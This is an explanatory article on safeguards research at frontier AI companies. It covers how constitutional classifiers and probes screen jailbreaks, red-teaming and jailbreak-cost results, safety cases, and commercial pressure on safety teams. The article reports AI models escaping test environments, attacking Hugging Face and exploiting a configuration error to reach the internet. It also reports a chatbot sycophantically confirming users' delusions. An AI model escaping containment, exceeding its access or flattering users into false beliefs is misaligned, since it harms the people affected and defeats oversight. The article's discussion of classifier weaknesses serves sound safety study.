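# Safeguards research inside frontier AI companies, and resigning over safety

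## What does a safeguards team in an AI company do?

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had led its Safeguards Research Team since it began work in early 2025. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes him telling colleagues that staff there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". How worrying that is depends on what such a team does and how much say it has.

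Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (the maker of Gemini), train the most capable general AI models of their time. Each employs people to find out what harm a new model could do and to limit that harm. Outsiders usually call this work "safety", but it includes two different jobs. Alignment researchers work on the model's own aims and conduct, trying to produce a model that does what its developers and users intend. Safeguards are measures around a deployed model (one that people are already using) that prevent, detect or respond to harmful use or behaviour. For example, a model working as a programming assistant inside a bank might delete records to hide a mistake. Alignment work would train the model not to do this, while a safeguard could be a second program that reads every command and blocks the deletion. The second program can work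 regardless of the first model's aims.

In practice, safeguards work overlaps with alignment work. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes further safety training of the model among its safeguards, though this could equally count as alignment. Sharma's team had ten members when Anthropic announced it, and they were to develop monitoring for misaligned models as well as for misuse by customers. Their other topics were resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and automated red teaming, in which software attacks a model the way a hostile user would.

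This was a small research group. Anthropic's broader Safeguards organisation does the daily work of building the infrastructure, running the safety mechanisms and maintaining the rules for users. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes it as a combination of specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The researchers invent defences and try to break them, and their colleagues in the larger organisation quickly find out whether those defences work with real customers.

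### From training to release

A new model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). So safety work has to begin during training, while alignment researchers are still shaping how the model behaves.

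OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company's current procedure, which has three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models look for a way out. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.

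OpenAI would eventually like to require a safety case at this point, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Google DeepMind already requires a document it calls a safety case once a model reaches one of its critical levels, and Sharma said he had written one of the first for AI, but the practice is still somewhat less developed than the term suggests.

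The next group tests for dangerous capabilities. It follows a safety framework, the company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which protections. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

Testing for such abilities is difficult because models keep improving between tests and a tester may fail to draw out everything a model can do. Google DeepMind addresses the first problem with "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. OpenAI addresses the second by treating a test result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because better tools may later get more out of the same model.

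On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model at the lower level, High. A model at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

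Safeguards staff are responsible for acting on a finding like that. Anthropic (2026) describes plans from 2024 for four layers of defence: limits on who gets what access, classifiers (models that screen prompts and answers in real time), slower monitoring after the fact, and a procedure for patching newly discovered jailbreaks. Safeguards staff also do some of their own testing before release, working with outside experts to probe the model on sensitive policy topics, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*.

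Some testers work for third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a company's models or investigate its incidents. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, and METR, a non-profit research group. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the government testers with deep expertise in intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, which a software company may lack. The companies keep considerable discretion over when to involve outsiders. Under its governance framework, OpenAI "may" seek their input, and Google DeepMind involves them "where required or appropriate".

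The results go into a safety report, or system card, which the company publishes with the model to describe its tests and risks. Google DeepMind publishes safety reports and summarises them in shorter model cards, according to its *Frontier safety* page. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, instead of with each model. Its own experts draft the report, and colleagues then criticise it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, a Risk Report adds an assessment of overall risk and the company's reasons for going ahead despite that risk.

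After a model is released, investigators look into misuse. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, they start with suspicious activity flagged by detection tools, enforcement staff or outside partners, and work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was. They then ban the accounts and use what they have learned to improve the defences.

### Who advises, who decides and who can veto

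After the safety report, the company decides whether to launch the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists oversight mechanisms and conditions for halting development among the features that companies' frameworks share. The people who hold these powers differ from company to company.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who stands above the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
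| Anthropic | Internal experts who draft the Risk Report, and staff who comment on it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | The AGI Futures Council, on broader questions | The Launch Review forum | No named body in the safety framework |

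Anthropic's rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, carries out and interprets the policy and approves launches under it. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the launch plans that depend on it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, ordinarily after making the decision. The trust appoints some of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company.

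There is one important exception. Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk on the world, but want to go ahead largely because competitors' models would pose much of that risk anyway. The company calls this marginal risk analysis. When it plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve, so each has a veto. Google DeepMind allows a similar argument less formally. Its reviewers may consider what other public models can already do as one of several factors in judging whether a release is acceptable. Anthropic's rule is stricter, but its own people judge whether a case has triggered it.

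Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticisms. But Anthropic is required to commission a full review only when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers then receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. The executives will ordinarily have decided by then, so the review is more like an audit than a condition of approval.

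OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, receives one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership can accept or reject that recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit parent, oversees the decision. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee had authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. These arrangements may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

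Who does the testing underneath that structure is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, senior specialists cover separate subjects, but the accounts differ over whether a team still exists to assess those risks together. Spreading the specialists out places them next to the engineers who can act on a warning, but it may also leave nobody with a view of the whole model or the standing to object to its release.

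Google DeepMind discloses the least. Its framework allows the release of a model with dangerous capabilities only after "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify, finds the remaining risk acceptable. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's one-paragraph section on governance thin and objects that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) adds that a Launch Review forum approves model releases, complemented by an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. The forum is probably the unnamed function, but Google does not say so.

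Under these published rules, a researcher who tests a model or builds its safeguards has no personal veto at any of the three companies. The closest thing to a veto is the approval of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Everyone below that level has to persuade someone else. Sometimes they seem to succeed, or the executives reach the same view on their own. In 2026, for example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

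### Why staff often see a risk first

Regulators and journalists mostly first encounter a model when it is released. By then, employees have trained and tested it, and may have been using it in their own work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked firms whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal use. Its *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) lists the answers as "before", "partial" or "after". Where the answer is "after", only employees are in a position to notice a problem between the start of broad internal use and the outside tests.

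Company rules allow such a gap. Google DeepMind requires protections against customer misuse only for models it releases externally, though it also reviews high-risk internal use of models that might escape human control or speed up AI research. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of those kinds than earlier models did.

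METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives theft as an example of a risk that begins before release. A company can withdraw a model that customers are misusing, but once a model has been trained, somebody can steal it even if the company stops the training. A test just before release comes too late to help with this.

After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026, they wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that "those of us who work on safety see risks before anyone else." They had an obvious interest in saying so, but two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as the technical contact for METR. OpenAI's governance framework also gives staff an early role by counting their warnings among the ways the company detects incidents. Employees can propose an incident for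 public disclosure, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group.

People who work closely with a model may still look for problems in the wrong place. The Hugging Face breakout, for example, went on for months before anyone caught it. But insiders reliably have better access to the evidence. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive each Risk Report in full, while the public version may omit trade secrets, legally restricted material and anything that could help someone cause harm.

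## What has safeguards research built and found?

Safeguards teams publish some of their research, so outsiders can check that part. Sharma's resignation letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, lists what he worked on there: the causes of chatbot flattery, defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, putting those defences into production, and one of the first safety cases for AI. His final project, according to the part of the letter Gizmodo quotes, was about how assistants could "make us less human or distort our humanity". The bioterrorism work is the easiest to evaluate, because it produced a working defence that people have since spent thousands of hours attacking.

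### Training a filter from written rules

Someone without scientific training who wants to make a weapon needs help with many separate steps, and usually cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little use to them. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous because it reliably gets past a chatbot's safeguards on most questions in a subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks with two extra models, one to screen what users ask and one to screen what the chatbot answers.

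The method begins with a "constitution", here a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests uses the rules to write both allowed and forbidden questions, and then answers them. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, combine them with known jailbreak techniques, and have a model generate further attacks. They also add ordinary harmless questions so that the classifiers learn not to block them. When a new threat appears, they can rewrite the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

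Both classifiers are language models that the researchers retrain on these examples. The input classifier reads the whole prompt. The output classifier has to judge a reply before it is complete, because users expect to see the reply as the chatbot writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts off the reply.

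In training, each complete reply has a label y, which is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. The researchers minimise

L = λ · L_next + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

where pₜ is the estimate after t tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. L_next is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, which limits how far the retraining changes the model, and λ sets its weight. At first, pₜ depends only on the classifier's score at token t. Over the first three-quarters of training, the researchers gradually replace this with the highest score so far, since a system that has cut off a reply cannot take the decision back.

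### How well the classifiers worked

The best-known result comes from a prototype that the researchers invited 405 people to attack through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to find security flaws. About 183 took an active part. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The attackers spent more than 3,000 hours, by the researchers' estimate, and submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions. But the prototype was too strict for anyone to use, because it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

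The team then built a more practical version. They wrote more rules about harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. This version covered only chemical weapons. They tested it with automated attacks instead of human ones, including 5,681 attempts of types they had kept out of the training data. Against a model that already had safety training, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and fewer than 5% succeeded with them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to generate replies.

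One version of the system survived thousands of hours of human attack, and a different version had the low refusal rate. The refusal figure of 0.38% is also rough, because it represents only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It also depends on how much the rules cover. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader weapons rules, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. People with innocent questions about chemistry were also refused more often than the average user.

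The evidence that classifiers improve on safety training alone is stronger. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the human attackers' prompts against several set-ups. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer about 16% of the time, and safety training reduced this to 14%. An input classifier brought it down to 2%, and the two classifiers together to 0.5%, so nearly all of the reduction against these attackers came from the classifiers.

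### The price of a refusal

A safeguard costs a company money even when it stops every attack. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, for example, a rise of 0.4 percentage points in wrongful refusals would block 400,000 more legitimate conversations daily. Some of those users would be paying customers who could easily switch to a competitor. The company also pays for the extra computing the safeguard uses on every harmless conversation.

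Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these drawbacks limited how widely Anthropic could use the first system. Their replacement does most of its screening with a linear probe. As a language model writes, it represents the text it is processing as large sets of numbers called activations. A probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers and converts it into a probability of harm. This takes very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For one of Google's open models, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

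The probe checks all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5% or so to a separate classifier. Passing a conversation on does not block it, so the probe can be oversensitive. The second classifier reads each answer together with the question, whereas the 2025 system examined them separately. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

During a month-long trial on live traffic, from December 2025, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries. At the illustrative 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 50,000, some of them rightly blocked. The system needed 3.5% of the extra computing that the older design needed. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, this time with eight forbidden questions. They found one jailbreak that worked on more than five of the questions and none that worked on all eight.

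Refusals probably fell by less than the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests, because Cunningham and colleagues measured a system of the older design and found that it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Cost and robustness improved more. The older design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attack queries, and the new one had one in 198,000, although a single failure is too few to give a precise rate. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version after substantial effort.

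### What outside testers found

Anthropic ran and graded most of this testing itself. Outside testers agree that the best safeguards are getting stronger, but they keep finding ways through. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort as the other to jailbreak for certain malicious requests. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

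Protection also varies within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of the institute's work by one of its researchers, reports that it takes five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes to break those against other harmful content. Davies also found that general ability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resist attack. Developers therefore have to fund work on safeguards and cannot expect them to improve just because their models do.

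In February 2026, a month after the paper on Anthropic's second system, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks, hours of human effort are probably a poor guide to how long a defence will last.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, compares companies' models by estimating how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every subject tested, and less than $300 was enough to break Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol,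 and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI warns that a good result does not certify a model as secure, since the test covers only a selection of attacks. For example, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June over a cybersecurity jailbreak and lifted the restriction after a fix, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The difference between companies may matter more than the exact prices. Someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok, so one company's safeguards only partly protect the public while a similarly capable model is easy to break.

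More recent results show the same unevenness. The security company Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the rate at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. A persistent attacker would succeed more often. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would produce at least one success about 25% of the time at the lower rate and 69% at the higher. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may ban the account before the twentieth.

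Classifiers offer much less protection when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, because users can then run the model without the classifiers. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for open models of proteins, but that further training by a user might undo the protection.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones about the same kinds of harm, with more weight on the refusals. If it counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would get the top score. Anthropic's first prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, would have lost points on such a measure for many of those refusals.

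### From test results to a safety case

A safety case has to connect results like these to a conclusion about real danger. Sharma's letter mentions his own early safety case without giving its title, but AISI published a template and an example around the same time. The template, released in November 2024, is for arguing that a system lacks a dangerous ability, in this instance offensive hacking. The example, released in May 2025, is a safety case for safeguards against misuse. Once a model has the dangerous ability, the first kind of argument no longer works and the company needs the second.

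The 2025 classifier paper contains a small piece of such an argument. Sharma and colleagues treat making a weapon as a series of steps and assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, based on their most successful attacker. For ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every one is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present the model as an illustration, not an estimate of real risk.

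The calculation relies heavily on the steps being independent. They would not be independent if an attacker had a universal jailbreak, because the attacker could use it at every step. A convincing safety case would therefore need good evidence that universal jailbreaks are very hard to find, or that the company would notice and fix one before anybody completed the series. AISI has broken every system it has tested, so the first claim is difficult to defend alone, and the safety case probably has to depend in large part on how quickly the company detects and fixes jailbreaks.

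### When users like the harmful answer

Jailbreak researchers assume that the user is the attacker, but Sharma's other research was about people who ask in good faith and get a bad answer that they like. Outside tests mostly don't cover this problem yet. Artificial Analysis, for example, lists sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy, as a subject for future versions of its index.

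In 2023 Sharma and others linked sycophancy to the way companies train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, a second model called the preference model learns to predict those ratings, and the company uses the predictions as a reward in further training. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. Later research has studied what triggers sycophancy and how often it causes harm. In April 2026 AISI reported that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is.

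Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million real Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead this person about what lives in the forest, pressure them into caring less about it, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

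A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such distortion. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. Software then grouped and summarised similar cases so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

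Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The typical severe case of distorted belief was a long exchange in which Claude confirmed a user's claim to be under surveillance or to have a divine mission, and the user built on each confirmation. Claude agreed with what the user already believed much more often than it invented claims outright.

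At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. That rate is somewhat higher than the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged in a trial covering the same week, although one figure counts conversations and the other queries. The problem was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

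Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it ("it wasn't me"). Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a minimum, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to tell the chatbot. But they could not follow people across conversations, so they could not tell how many of the beliefs lasted. The results cover only Claude, and other chatbots may differ.

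The problem may be growing. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before, but the researchers could not separate the models' effect from changes in who gave feedback or how much people were willing to confide.

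Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to the average conversation. Users who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it gave lower ratings than average, but those who had come to believe something false still gave higher ones. A company that trained directly on these ratings could make its chatbot worse for its users.

The researchers also tested Anthropic's own preference model. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a model to distort someone's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Picking from more replies neither substantially raised nor lowered the share of chosen replies that would disempower the user. To lower that share, a company would probably have to train its chatbot to give some answers that users like less.

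## What happens when safety work conflicts with commercial aims?

Anthropic updated its most capable models in September 2026 partly in response to complaints that the first versions cost too much and refused requests too readily, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and had to convince investors that they were growing fast while also convincing governments that their models were safe.

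Safety staff depend on executives for computing power, time to test, colleagues, and rules the company will follow. Executives also make the final decision on launches. Commercial pressure can affect safety work through any of these. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, probably in part because so many of its former staff have spoken publicly.

### Computing power

Researchers who study how to control AI need the same specialised chips that their company uses to train its next model and serve its customers. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over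 those four years.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received close to the promised 20%. They said that the team got far less through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not comment for the article.

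The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. Without a yearly schedule, OpenAI could hardly break the promise before the fourth year, and it closed the team after ten months. The share was also only of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which would become a smaller part of its total as it bought more. OpenAI expected many teams to contribute to the problem, so it could have counted their computing power toward the promise too.

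Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. If they are right, the team's resources depended heavily on one person's standing. Another source said the problems had existed from the start, which would mean OpenAI never properly funded its promise, even while Sutskever was there to defend it.

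Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that the company had to keep improving its safety work. They wanted much more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about controlling future ones. This is a reasonable research position, and many alignment researchers also prefer to work with real models. But it favours the kind of safety work that a company needs anyway to launch its next product.

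### Time for testing

A company can also shorten the time between finishing a model and releasing it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, said some of its dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

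Both accounts could be accurate. Automation saves a lot of time on existing tests, but it helps less when testers are still finding out what a new model can do.

Other companies have published their safety reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a safety report in August. In such cases, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company tested the model late or only wrote up the results late.

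### Closing teams

OpenAI has closed other teams since Superalignment. Miles Brundage led its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He left in October 2024, writing that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for it. He also wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry, and it moved his colleagues to other teams.

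In February 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, which was meant to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, as Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported. The team had six or seven people. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company and gave the team's leader, Josh Achiam, a new role as chief futurist. OpenAI disputes the Financial Times' account of the Preparedness team, but if that account is right, the company closed four such teams in a little over two years.

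The number of safety teams OpenAI has closed is weak evidence about how much safety research it does, because reassigned staff may well continue the same work. It is better evidence about how much influence safety researchers have. A named team with its own leader can ask for chips and publish a record of its requests, while a researcher inside a product group has to persuade a manager who has a product to deliver.

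### Advertising in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she accepted that AI is expensive to run and that advertising is not wrong in itself, but she objected to the incentives it would create. People had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, and she argued that earning money from advertising would give OpenAI a growing reason to exploit what they had said. She compared OpenAI to Facebook, which in her view had abandoned its early privacy promises under similar pressure.

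OpenAI's rules prohibit advertisements from influencing answers, require them to be labelled and kept separate from the answers, and prohibit advertisers from seeing conversations. Hitzig predicted that OpenAI would later come under pressure to weaken such rules, so its keeping them now does not show whether she was right. She also had no breach to cite. The conversations she worried about resemble those in which Sharma and his colleagues found the most potential for distorting a user's judgement, so a chatbot company probably has more to exploit than a search engine company does.

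That month it also became public that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a policy executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company says her objections were not the reason.

### Changing the rules

Hitzig feared that OpenAI would gradually bend its rules, but a company can also rewrite them openly. Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It removed the pledge in February 2026. The Straits Times noted the removal in *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), when another researcher resigned that September.

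Anthropic's reason, given in the new version of the policy, was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, it could make the world less safe. "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", Anthropic wrote, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Time magazine, Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

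This argument works only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and if those companies would not also slow down if it did. Outside graders think it is somewhat more careful. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, the highest overall grade of any company, and OpenAI a C, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. But both received a D+ for existential safety, which covers threats to human survival, so Anthropic has only a small advantage to justify a decision to keep building.

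Almost any company can also use this argument, for as long as it has a less careful rival. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted the AI researcher Samuel Marks as saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) made the similar point that executives under competitive pressure fear losing their lead if they show restraint.

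Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's reviewers may also take other companies' public models into account, so a careless competitor can now weaken the standard to some extent at all three companies.

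### Slowing down after the Hugging Face attack

A few months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals, after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced within about a week of each other that their models had accessed real computer systems without permission, and that both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections. In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), US states allege that OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI.

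OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller tests. Many other research projects stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment projects. OpenAI said the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

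OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. It estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. The Superalignment promise was also 20%, but of a different total. OpenAI found the computing power for monitoring within weeks of a public attack, while the Superalignment team, which worked on a more distant danger, had struggled to get any extra.

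In September the monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again, from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes. In November OpenAI said its stricter requirements for evidence were slowing releases but gave it more confidence when it did release a model.

These pauses are stronger evidence of OpenAI's intentions than its published promises, because the company lost time and money by pausing. But they lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to a company that halted indefinitely, which was Anthropic's worry. OpenAI also had good reasons to look careful at the time. State officials were investigating, and California sued the company in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped test environments.

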